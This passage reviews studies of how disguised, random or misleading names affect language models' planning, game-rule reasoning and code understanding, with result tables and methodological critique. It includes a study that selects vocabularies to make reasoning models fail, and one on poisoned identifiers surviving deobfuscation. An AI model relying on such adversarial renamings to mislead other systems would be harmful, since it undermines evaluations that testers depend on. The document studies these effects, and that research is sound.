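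A separate set of tests in the same paper complicates the result. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of 40 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 35% of 40 disguised ones, while a smaller Qwen model fell from 40% to zero and Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. Debnath and colleagues call the larger model's result an open question. A likely contributor is that the two sets of puzzles were generated separately, so one may have been easier than the other. The gradual experiment is better evidence because it used the same 40 puzzles throughout.

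In Debnath's test, 40% of the plans were still valid after every name had changed. The ordinary models in the 2024 study, some of them stronger at standard Blocksworld, almost never solved a Mystery Blocksworld puzzle. But the tests differed. Debnath's puzzles came from a set in which half the solutions take four actions or fewer, and the new names were placeholders like "act3", which are easy to copy and don't suggest fighting or eating. We therefore can't infer from the near-zero 2024 scores how ordinary models would do on disguised puzzles of other sizes or with other words.

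### Names chosen to mislead

*EvoPlan* (2026), which combines language models with conventional planning methods, reports that misleading English words were harder than gibberish for the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The misleading words made the model reason for longer, and the system needed a larger token budget to do well. With the larger model gpt-oss-120b, the system did well on a smaller budget. Language models planning without the rest of the system solved none of the puzzles disguised with either misleading words or gibberish, so the collapse seen in early tests still occurs in some recent ones.

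In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (November 2026), Obadinma and Zhu measured how bad the effect can get. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on Blocksworld and two simple tasks in a small grid. In Go To Object, the model directs an agent to a particular object, and in Unlock, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The last column of the table shows results for names selected because they made models fail. Each figure comes from 250 puzzles, and they used a conventional solver to confirm that the renamed ones could still be solved.

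| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names a model invented to deceive | Names selected to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Go To Object, R1 | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 77% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

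On Unlock, the selected names lowered scores far more than random words did. R1 lost 10 points with random words and 69 with the selected names. The difference was smaller in Blocksworld, and almost absent for o4-mini, because random words had already halved its score. Names that a model merely invented to be deceptive sometimes lowered scores less than random words did, so it is hard to predict which words will be harmful.

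R1 could interpret most of the disguised names when that was its only task, but it often failed to do so while also making a plan, so the failures don't seem to come from the names being unreadable. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to work out an ordinary name for every symbol from the rules of the task, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies in which it had failed the puzzles. It usually solved the Go To Object puzzles once they were rewritten with its own translations. Obadinma and Zhu also found that neither high perplexity nor long inputs were the main cause of the failures.

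GPT-4, by contrast, gained little from having the translation. The difference may be due partly to the models and partly to the design, since R1 no longer saw the misleading words after the rewriting. R1's result is more worrying for testers because R1 could do both parts of the task, but its score of 29% with the original disguise would have suggested that it couldn't.

In its written reasoning for Go To Object puzzles, R1 used words of self-correction, such as "wait", about 61 times per puzzle with the original names, about 34 times with selected names when it still succeeded, and only 4 times with selected names when it failed. It may not have noticed that its plan was going wrong, but the figures can't show whether the lack of corrections caused the failures. The difference was much smaller in Blocksworld, with 45 corrections for the original names and 43 for the names with which R1 failed.

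Feedback helped more on some puzzles than on others. When R1 could retry failed plans, for up to three attempts in total, its Blocksworld score with the selected names rose from 33% to 76%, but its Unlock score rose only from 14% to 27%. In another setup, the model chose one action at a time and received the result before choosing the next. R1 then reached 92% on Go To Object and 53% on Unlock, but Blocksworld scores fell.

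The selected names are a worst case, and randomly drawn words are unlikely to be as harmful. But Mystery Blocksworld's creators chose its words to be misleading, and other misleading words could have produced quite different scores on the same puzzle.

### Twenty vocabularies for one puzzle

Kharlapenko and colleagues measured this spread by giving QwQ-32B the same 300 puzzles in all 20 vocabularies. It solved 96% of them with ordinary names. The table shows some of the disguises, listing the words for "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack" in that order.

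| Words for the four actions | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (Mystery Blocksworld) | 33% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

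The researchers suggest that words are most harmful when they belong together. "Plant", "nurture", "prune" and "harvest" describe a familiar sequence, and a model may keep treating it as gardening. "Whisper" and "entangle" have no usual order, so they don't interfere with the rules in the same way. This fits the account that models have a prior favouring familiar sequences of words.

The pattern has exceptions. The cooking words also belong together, yet QwQ did about as well with them as with most unrelated words. "Release" for picking up a block and "grasp" for putting it down mislead in a different way, by nearly reversing the true meanings. "Connect" and "disconnect" describe stacking and unstacking quite well, but results with that vocabulary were among the worst. Each vocabulary also had its own words for the relations, such as "crystal" and "vortex" in the gardening version, and these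 may have contributed to the differences. The explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there were only one or two vocabularies of each type.

QwQ's reasoning was limited to 24,576 tokens. Successful attempts at Mystery Blocksworld typically used 15,000 to 20,000, so some attempts may have failed because they ran out of tokens. If QwQ takes longer to adapt to some vocabularies, the limit would exaggerate the differences in performance between them.

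### How a disguised action changes inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know how QwQ uses its long reasoning. At the start, the list of numbers that represents "attack" should mostly reflect the word's ordinary meaning. If the model learns to use "attack" as a name for picking up a block, the numbers should become more like those for "whisper" or "plant" in versions of the puzzle where these words name the same action.

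To test this, the researchers divided the written reasoning into stretches and averaged the numbers for each action over all its appearances in a stretch. Then they subtracted what the four actions had in common:

distinctive part of "attack" = average for "attack" − average for all four actions

They compared the results across vocabularies with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between words for the same action rose as the reasoning went on and levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, roughly when QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Words for different actions stayed less similar throughout.

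The representations of ordinary names changed in the same way. At the start of a standard Blocksworld puzzle, QwQ's representation of "pick up" had almost nothing in common with the one it eventually formed for "attack" in the disguised version, but it grew more similar as the model worked through the puzzle. The model apparently builds a meaning specific to the puzzle whether or not the name helps.

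The researchers also ran QwQ's base model, which lacks the reasoning training, on the text that QwQ had written. The base model's representations changed in much the same way, but a little more slowly, so the ability to give a word a new meaning doesn't come from reasoning training. The training seems to make the model write thousands of tokens about the puzzle, which gives the new meanings time to form. This may help explain the early collapse, since a model that answered after a few hundred tokens was still using the words' old meanings.

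However, similar numbers don't prove that the model uses them. A word's representation also reflects the text around it, and words for the same action appear in similar sentences. To test whether the changes in these representations matter for solving puzzles, the researchers had to alter the representations.

### Changing the representations

In the main experiment, the researchers took representations from late in successful attempts and mixed them into an early part of the reasoning on other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever the name of an action or relation appeared, they changed the model's numbers in one layer:

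new state = ⅔ × old state + ⅓ × late representation

They then rescaled the result so that its overall size stayed the same. If the late representations contain something useful, giving them to the model early should improve its performance.

In the conditions with a statistically reliable effect, accuracy rose only slightly, by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over 14 vocabularies. Representations averaged across all the vocabularies worked at least as well as those from the same vocabulary, which supports the idea that they capture the action rather than the word. Random numbers in the same layer of the model did not improve accuracy.

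The gains for individual vocabularies were sometimes larger. Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33% to as much as 44%, and the gardening version from 5% to 14%, while the legal version barely changed. These are the best results from four different layers, with about 100 puzzles each, so they partly reflect luck, and the average is more reliable.

Two other interventions gave similar results. In the first, the researchers subtracted the new representations between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, and accuracy was 2.9 points lower than when they subtracted the representations of the wrong actions. In the second, they replaced the words' representations entirely with the averages across vocabularies, and QwQ did better with the right averages than with shuffled ones. But it still solved a reasonable number of puzzles when all the actions had the same representation, so it must also have had other ways of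 telling them apart, perhaps from the surrounding text.

Some of the findings don't fully fit the explanation. In the later layers, adding the representation of the wrong action improved accuracy about as much as adding the right one. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the representations of all four actions share some useful structure, but leave the question open. The experiments also cover only one model and one puzzle.

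Even random numbers improved accuracy in the early layers, where a model normally works out a word's ordinary meaning. The researchers suggest that the noise helped by disrupting this process. If so, QwQ had difficulty with a word like "attack" partly because the word's ordinary meaning interfered.

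## Pseudowords, random strings, dictionary words and single letters compared

Most of the planning studies compared ordinary names with one or two disguises, and some also changed other things, such as the language of the rules. Two studies from 2026 kept the task fixed and varied only the kind of label. Random strings were the best disguise in one study and unusable in the other.

### A vault with renamed doors

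Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues built the *Lomekwi* game to see whether a model invents a tool when nobody suggests it. The model is in a vault with 9 to 11 locked doors and must open them all within a limited number of actions. It can examine an object, combine two objects it holds, or use an object on a door. Each of these counts as one action, but picking up an object does not count.

Examining a door gives the model a piece of material called a shard and the key to a randomly chosen door, which is often a key it already has. There are two to four kinds of shard, and one pair combines into a machine that produces the right key for any door. The prompt doesn't include this information. The model can either look for the machine or "grind", which means examining doors until it has every key.

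With n doors, grinding takes on average

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) + n

actions. The first part is for finding the keys and the second for using them. For ten doors this is about 39, and the researchers allow 20% more, which makes 47. A player who only grinds then has about an 81% chance of opening every door. Building the machine is safer.

In every episode, the game draws new labels for the doors, the keys, the machine and each kind of shard. Doors and keys also have numbers, so a game with single letters might have doors k_1 to k_10 and keys x_1 to x_10. The researchers compared three sources of labels.

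| Kind of label | How they made it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords | 4 to 8 letters, pronounceable | mifkand, skond, varmkey |
| Random strings | digits and letters in either case | 5GOSZE6r, kP9wz |
| Single letters | one lowercase letter | k, x |

Any two pseudowords or random strings had to differ by at least three single-character edits, so that an error of one or two characters couldn't turn one label into another. The filter for real words inside pseudowords checks only the first four and last four letters, so "varmkey" passes even though it ends in "key". The game involves finding keys and assigns labels at random, so "varmkey" could name a door or a shard.

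A second test by the same group removes this kind of bias more thoroughly. The model has a long division to do and up to 20 tools with names like "tool_a", one of which is supposed to give the answer. In the run, every tool returns "no result". The researchers then score the run once for each tool, as if that tool had been the right one. A tendency to try "tool_a" first can't raise or lower a model's score, because every tool counts as the right one equally often.

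### Forty games with each kind of label

Claude Opus 4.8 played 40 games with each kind of label, in otherwise identical vaults. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which still work when a score is zero.

| Kind of label | Games solved | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudowords | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Random strings | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| Single letters | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50–78% |

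Chance can't explain the failure with random strings, but the results for pseudowords and single letters differ by only two games. If the true difference were five percentage points, a tester would need roughly 1,500 games of each kind to detect it reliably. Comparing the results vault by vault might take fewer games, but the paper gives only the totals.

The evidence against pseudowords therefore comes from the transcripts. In one episode, Opus wrote that it had received a hint, "THREE AS ONE", about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph". The game had given no such hint. Opus then made up several magical objects, including a "rollback ward", a sphere that could reset the vault and a weapon called a "wardbane", and wrote its own victory messages.

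The rest of the prompt probably contributed to the invented rules. It describes a sealed vault and offers commands like "examine" and "combine", as in an old text adventure, where a word like "mifkand" would fit well. But Opus had the same prompt when the labels were letters, and the researchers saw no invented rules. The pseudowords seem to have mattered in combination with the setting, so they might do less harm in a plain puzzle about blocks.

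Whether the invented rules matter when the success rates are so similar depends on what a test is supposed to measure. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues break success down like this:

P(solve) = P(hold the right shards) × P(build the machine, given those shards) × P(solve, given the machine) + P(solve without the machine)

Two kinds of label could produce the same total from very different parts. The paper's main finding is that the second factor tended to be lower for larger models than for smaller ones in the same family. If Opus focused on imaginary wards, it could miss the machine and still open the doors by grinding, which would look like a failure to recognise a tool. The researchers used single letters for all their main results to avoid this. But they don't report the build rates for each kind of label or how many of the 40 transcripts contained invented rules, so the size of the problem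 is unknown.

In the random-string transcripts, Opus made different mistakes. It lost track of what it was holding, misremembered items and gave commands for objects that didn't exist.

### Thirty-five games in four vocabularies

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested whether models can follow game rules written in a formal logic language. A rule for tic-tac-toe, for example, might state that a symbol fills a column if it appears in all three rows of that column. The 35 games included chess, several kinds of checkers and a Rubik's cube.

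In the test that compared labels, each model received the full rules and a sequence of five moves in one prompt. The model had to list every fact that would be true afterwards, and its answer counted as exact only if it contained all of those facts and no others.

The researchers renamed everything except the keywords of the logic language. "Cell" became "term12" as a placeholder, "openvessel" as a dictionary word and "AoinIj6" as a random string. At least in the published examples, the dictionary words are mostly unusual compounds, longer and stranger than "chair" or "forest". Unlike the vault game, this study drew its labels once and used them in every game, so one badly chosen label could affect many results.

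The table shows the share of exact answers.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline "mild", which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-OSS. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between 12% and 29% of its exact answers, depending on the label, while GPT-OSS lost about 80% with random strings or placeholders and 96% with dictionary words. With ordinary names, GPT-OSS predicted the result of a single move exactly 81% of the time, so it wasn't simply unable to read the rules.

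Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table may understate the loss. On one version of checkers with ordinary names, 75% of its answers were exact and its average overlap with the correct facts was also 75%, so all its other answers must have scored zero. The researchers give a zero when their software can't read an answer, and they report that this model sometimes misplaced brackets. With random strings, its average overlap on the same game was 99.6%. Formatting errors therefore probably lowered some of the scores for ordinary names and made the disguises look less harmful.

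Llama's result with random strings comes almost entirely from two versions of tic-tac-toe, where all its answers were exact, compared with only about half with ordinary names. It scored zero on 32 of the other 33 games, so its average is weak evidence about random strings in general.

### How good were the random strings?

The researchers conclude that random strings were the best disguise, better than placeholders. They suggest that a model may confuse "term1" and "term2" because they look so similar, while random strings are easy to tell apart. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Two of the four models gave slightly more exact answers with placeholders, and when the researchers compared the two kinds of label game by game, they found no statistically reliable difference for any model.

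The evidence against dictionary words is stronger. Dictionary words came last for all four models, and were reliably worse than random strings for every model except Llama. Two of those three results only narrowly passed the usual significance threshold, and the researchers ran 24 such tests, so the consistent ranking is more persuasive than any single test. The researchers attribute the poor scores to everyday meanings that conflict with the rules, but "openvessel" doesn't obviously conflict with any rule of checkers. Long compounds made from a small set of nature words may also just be hard to tell apart.

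Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't do reliably worse with random strings than with ordinary names either. The researchers take this as a sign that it depends less on meaningful names than the other models do. But a test with 35 games can easily miss a real loss of nine points.

### Why the two studies disagree

Random strings were also close to unusable for GPT-OSS, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. But they have worked with other models. GPT-4o added numbers more accurately when random strings stood for the digits than when words did, QwQ-32B solved more block puzzles with random strings than with any other disguise, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning tasks with them as with ordinary names. Opus 4.8's score of zero therefore needs an explanation.

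The form of the strings probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Both used short mixtures of digits, capitals and lowercase letters, and "5GOSZE6r" doesn't look any harder than "AoinIj6".

**Exact copying** also explains little here, although it seemed a natural explanation for long labels in planning puzzles. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that frontier models copy random strings of letters almost perfectly. A model can copy by finding where the last few characters appeared earlier and writing whatever came next. A few characters are enough to identify the place in random text, but not in a long run of the same letter, where the models often stopped too early or carried on too long.

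*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports failures on strings made from only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. In the small model Qwen3-8B, the failures persisted after extra training on the task. Such strings also contain many repeated patterns. Neither paper gives a reason to expect a frontier model to misspell an eight-character label.

The chess results support the same conclusion. If describing each of a chessboard's 64 squares takes a fact with about four labels, a complete answer contains about 250 labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave exact answers in 55% of its chess trials with random strings, compared with 65% with ordinary names.

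Keeping track over many turns is a better candidate. In the logic games, the rules define how every label behaves and the model writes its answer once, whereas in the vault it has to learn what a label stands for from messages about what falls out of a door. The status line after each turn shows only the number of open doors and the actions left, so the model has to work out what it holds from earlier messages. The model is told to think briefly, with a limit of 1,500 tokens per turn, and working through ten doors takes about 40 actions.

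The logic games offer some indirect support. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between ordinary names and placeholders grew from about 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, but the researchers didn't publish this comparison for random strings. Opus also had to keep track of pseudowords, which were just as new to it as random strings, yet it solved 60% of the games with pseudowords and none with random strings. That gap is surprisingly large if the only difference is that "5GOSZE6r" is harder to remember than "mifkand".

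**The model** may also matter, since the logic games included no Claude model. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide for software engineers, reports that Claude retrieved information more precisely when readable names, or even plain numbers starting from zero, replaced long machine-generated identifiers. This fits the vault results, as those agents also handled labels over several steps. But the guide gives no figures, and the identifiers it discusses are typically 36 characters long.

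**The game's software** could also be responsible. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues say that the program that reads the model's commands is case-insensitive. If it converts a command to lower case but stores the object's name as "5GOSZE6r", it will reject a label that the model copied perfectly. Only the random strings contain capitals, so this fault would reduce their score to about zero without affecting the other two kinds of label. It could also explain some of the confusion in the transcripts, because a model whose correct commands keep failing may start to guess. Nothing in the paper shows that the program has this fault, but it would be easy to check because the researchers have published the complete logs.

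### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, a tester could run the vault game with random strings again and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the game | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|
| Use only small letters and digits in the strings | Any mishandling of capitals by the software |
| Show the possible commands as a numbered list and let the model answer with a number | Writing the labels |
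| List what the model holds, and what kind of object each label refers to, after every turn | Remembering what the labels stand for |

If the score recovered with the list of held objects but not with numbered commands, the difficulty would be in keeping track of those objects. If lowercase letters alone restored the score, the original zero would be due to the software and wouldn't be evidence about Opus. Running the unchanged game on Gemini 2.5 Pro would show how much the result depends on the model. Forty games per version should be plenty, because the difference to be explained is large, at 60 points.

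Świechowski's group could also run the reverse test, giving Gemini the five moves one at a time and asking for the new state after each. If random strings then hurt performance much more than they do in a single prompt, the number of turns would be the likely cause.

### Empty labels and usable labels

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues consider single letters the best compromise between meaningless labels and usable ones. This is reasonable for a game with five to seven labels, but the logic games have far more names to replace than the alphabet has letters.

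Even single letters carry some meaning. "X" often stands for an unknown quantity and "n" for a number. *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) had three models rate made-up words that differed by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov", on qualities like size, brightness and speed. Changing the letter shifted the ratings in a consistent direction across many words. A slight hint that something is large or bright is unlikely to matter in a vault, but it could in a test about physical objects.

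Single letters can also cause trouble with software. The program in the vault game removes articles such as "a" and "the" from commands, and the paper's example labels include "a". If a shard is called "a", the program might read "combine a k" as a command with only one object. It is unclear whether this ever happened, but a tester could avoid the risk by not using "a" as a label.

Some tasks need more usable labels than others. In a game that lasts 40 turns, a model has to keep reusing the same labels, so a short label is worth using even if it carries a slight association. Pseudowords are riskier when the setting already resembles a story. Dictionary words carry the most associations and gave the worst results in the logic games, so they are better for testing resistance to misleading names than for testing reasoning.

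A tester can also rename only some of the items. In an earlier pilot of the vault game, *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) renamed only the machine and the parts needed to build it. Doors and keys kept plain numbers, which the model finds easy to use, so it could always follow the grinding route. This design confines the difficulty of strange labels to the part of the task being tested. Opus 4.8 solved four of eight games, a sample too small to compare with the later results.

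## Code, rule systems and software tools with uninformative names

A computer uses a variable's name only to tell that variable apart from the others. Renaming variables consistently therefore leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, and anyone can get the correct output by running it. If a model reliably predicts the output of a program but not of a renamed copy, the change of names caused the errors.

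Here is a three-line Python function that adds two numbers, with three sets of names.

| Helpful names | Empty names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| `def add_tax(price, tax):` | `def func1(var1, var2):` | `def apply_discount(price, discount):` |
| `total = price + tax` | `var3 = var1 + var2` | `reduced = price + discount` |
| `return total` | `return var3` | `return reduced` |

Given 100 and 20, all three versions return 120. Someone who trusted the names in the last column would expect 80.

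Tests on real code are messier, because code often comes with an English description. In *ALIAS* (2026), models write formal specifications of software from such descriptions. The test renames the parts of each specification and replaces the matching names in the description, but many of these names are everyday words that the description also uses elsewhere. For 199 of 219 such names, the words still appeared in the description after the renaming. A model that does equally well with the original and the new names may therefore have got the old meaning from the description.

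### Describing code and predicting its output

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed code in four ways:

- **Placeholders** such as "class1" and "var2".
- **Look-alike names**, which are long strings of characters that are hard to tell apart.
- **Words from another field**, such as "adrenaline_fd" in code that has nothing to do with medicine.
- **Misleading names**, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds numbers.

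In the first test, four models were asked to describe what a piece of code does. The code came from ClassEval, a collection of larger programs with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming-contest problems. GPT-4o graded the descriptions from 0 to 100.

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | Contest code, original | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
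| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

GPT-4o identified one program as the game Minesweeper when the code had its original names. After the renaming, it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game. Renaming removed less information from contest code, where variable names are typically about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval.

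The drop on ClassEval is poor evidence of weak reasoning. A function that adds two numbers might be adding tax to a price or one distance to another, and sometimes a reader can tell which only from the names. A human programmer would also lose this information if the names were removed.

Predicting a program's output is a fairer test, since the answer depends only on its structure. For this test, Le and colleagues kept the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from the contests, and ran each model five times. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the contest code.

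| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike names | Words from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Look-alike names lowered accuracy the most in all four models, by an average of 14 points. Misleading names lowered it by only 3. If the models had mainly been relying on what the names mean, misleading names should have been among the worst. This suggests that much of the loss came from difficulty telling similar names apart.

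The ClassEval results are less consistent. Llama did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names, while DeepSeek V3 fell from 90% to 69% with look-alike names. With 37 programs, each one is worth almost three percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Le and colleagues suggest instead that familiar names help a model recall answers it has memorised. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs and counting how often a model answered with the output for the old input. GPT-4o did so 13 times on contest code with the original names, five times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. This is good evidence that names can trigger recall.

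But recall explains little of the drop in accuracy. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's recall but lowered its accuracy by less than one point, so memorised answers can't have added much to its original score. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on the contest code, yet its accuracy fell by more than seven points with look-alike names.

Misleading names matter more when a task leaves room for interpretation. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, moved names from one piece of code into an unrelated one. The models' answers often shifted towards the meaning of the code the names came from. Special instructions and extra training did not remove the problem. The effect was smaller when a model had to work out a variable's type, such as number or text, and the surrounding code determined the answer. This fits the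 earlier finding that irrelevant words influence open-ended tasks most. The models were fairly old, though, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 among the larger ones.

Programmers rely on names too, and Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues in code gave people false first impressions. They argue that a model shouldn't ignore names but should revise its reading when the code contradicts them.

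### Changing the rules of the language

Renaming variables leaves the programming language itself familiar. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the language as well. They used a small version of the programming language C, put its complete formal rules in the prompt, and asked models for the final value of every variable. The language came in three versions:

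- In the standard version, every symbol has its usual meaning.
- In the swapped version, familiar operators trade meanings. For example, "+" subtracts and "<" means "greater than", so "5 + 2" gives 3.
- In the version with new symbols, characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords.

Before the main test, the researchers checked whether the models could match single rules to English descriptions. Most did so almost perfectly in all three versions, so they could read the notation.

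The main test used 162 programs, typically 19 lines long, adapted from human-written code. These are some of the results when the rules spelled out every small step of a calculation.

| Model | Standard | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with written reasoning | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
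| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The reasoning models did much worse with swapped operators than with new symbols. The rules in one prompt have to outweigh the many times "+" meant addition in the training data, whereas an unfamiliar character has no usual meaning to override. GPT-4o also did worse on the disguised sums when they used familiar words than when they used random strings.

The scores also depend on how the rules are written. When the same test used a second notation, in which each rule covers more of a calculation, QwQ-32B's score with swapped operators rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. The 7% score therefore doesn't measure how strongly the usual meaning of "+" influences QwQ's answers.

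The paper's title is also too strong, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the altered rules on nearly all of the short programs and lost at most six points in either notation.

On longer programs, produced by an automatic generator and typically about 800 lines long, Gemini scored 69% in the standard version, 39% with swapped operators and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Models may revert to the usual meanings more often when a task is hard for them. Alternatively, altered rules may slightly raise the error rate on each line, and these errors add up over hundreds of lines. An answer also counted as wrong if any variable was wrong. With swapped operators, Gemini still got 71% of the variables right on average.

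In the hardest task, models had to write out every step of a program's execution, along with the rule that justified it. Only four models ever succeeded, and Gemini, the best of them, managed 32% with the standard language and 35% with either altered version. The altered symbols made little difference in this task, so the low scores reflect its length and the precision it requires.

### New symbols without extra tokens

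A tokenizer splits each rare character into several tokens, which raised the typical length of a short program from 81 tokens to 142. The models might have done worse because the text was longer and more fragmented, which is a possible confound.

To check this, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the rare characters with symbols that are each one token for GPT-4o-mini, and kept everything else the same.

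| Rules and type of answer | Rare characters | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules, direct answer | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Detailed rules, written reasoning | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| Coarser rules, direct answer | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Coarser rules, written reasoning | 18.1% | 16.9% |

Accuracy stayed low and fell slightly. If extra tokens had been the main problem, removing them should have brought the scores much closer to those for the standard language, which were 65% and 78% with written reasoning. Splitting symbols into pieces was therefore not the main cause of GPT-4o-mini's failure on this task.

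The control covers only GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models that sometimes had trouble matching the detailed rules to their descriptions. A stronger model might have gained something from shorter symbols. With rare characters, GPT-4o-mini scored 18.1% in the control, against 38% in the main test with coarser rules and written reasoning. That difference is far larger than the one the control was meant to measure, although it doesn't suggest that single tokens would have helped.

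The control also doesn't separate unfamiliar symbols from meaningless ones. Symbols with their own token are usually common, so they probably already have some associations. And because the control replaced only short symbols, it provides little evidence about a label like "j4gv801gnu2it0yj", which a model has to reproduce repeatedly.

A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), used single-token symbols from the start and an easier task, in which the model only had to say whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. The open models tested still did especially poorly with both swapped operators and new symbols, so extra tokens can't explain the poor results with new symbols here either.

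The two changes are hard to compare on this task, though, because they affect different symbols. Each faulty program contained one of five mistakes, such as dividing by zero or using "break" outside a loop. Swapping operators changes the symbol for division but not the symbols involved in the other four mistakes, so a model can often find the error by reading the code as usual. The new symbols also replace "break" and other keywords. Which change makes the task harder may therefore depend on which symbols a model needs for the answer.

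### Newer models

The strongest models in those studies date from 2025. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested newer ones on logic programs, where "not" can follow different rules. In some systems, "not X" holds whenever the program fails to prove X. The prompt specified one of four such systems, and a solver supplied the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on all four. The older o4-mini scored between 98% and 100% on three and 81% on the fourth, and smaller open models did much worse.

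So the best recent models can set aside one meaning of a familiar word and use another, at least in programs of limited size. But the four systems are established conventions that a model may have seen in training, which makes them easier than rules invented for a test. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) reports that three frontier models often fell back on the usual meaning in 30 logic and circuit problems designed as traps.

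Knowing what code does also doesn't guarantee that a model will name it correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 disguised programs that contained wrong but plausible names and asked it to rebuild readable code. The model usually kept the wrong names, even where its own comments described the operation correctly. It did correct the same kind of wrong name when the code was already readable.

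The correct comments suggest that the model understood the code despite keeping the wrong names. It may have kept them for the same reason that someone restoring a damaged document might reasonably keep the original wording, mistakes included. The study covered only two programs, and one researcher both designed the tests and judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong. Even so, it shows why a tester shouldn't infer from a wrong label that a model has misunderstood the thing it labels.

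### Tools called "func" and a number

Names have a practical purpose in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling external software functions known as tools. The prompt normally gives each tool's name, inputs and description. A model can still choose the right tool without using its name if the description is good enough.

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tools for answering questions from databases. One tool has a long name containing "get_free_meal_count_ratio" and takes an input called "county_name". The researchers replaced such names with "func" or "ARG" plus a number, but kept the descriptions, such as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county".

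The tests used three collections of tools. In the first, each question has its own tool, so one call is enough. Agents completed up to 50% of these tasks with the original names, and renaming the tools lowered performance by only about 3%. The second collection has seven general tools, for operations like filtering and sorting. The third splits those operations into many narrower functions and adds one for retrieving each column of the data. With renamed tools, success fell nearly to zero on both the second and third collections.

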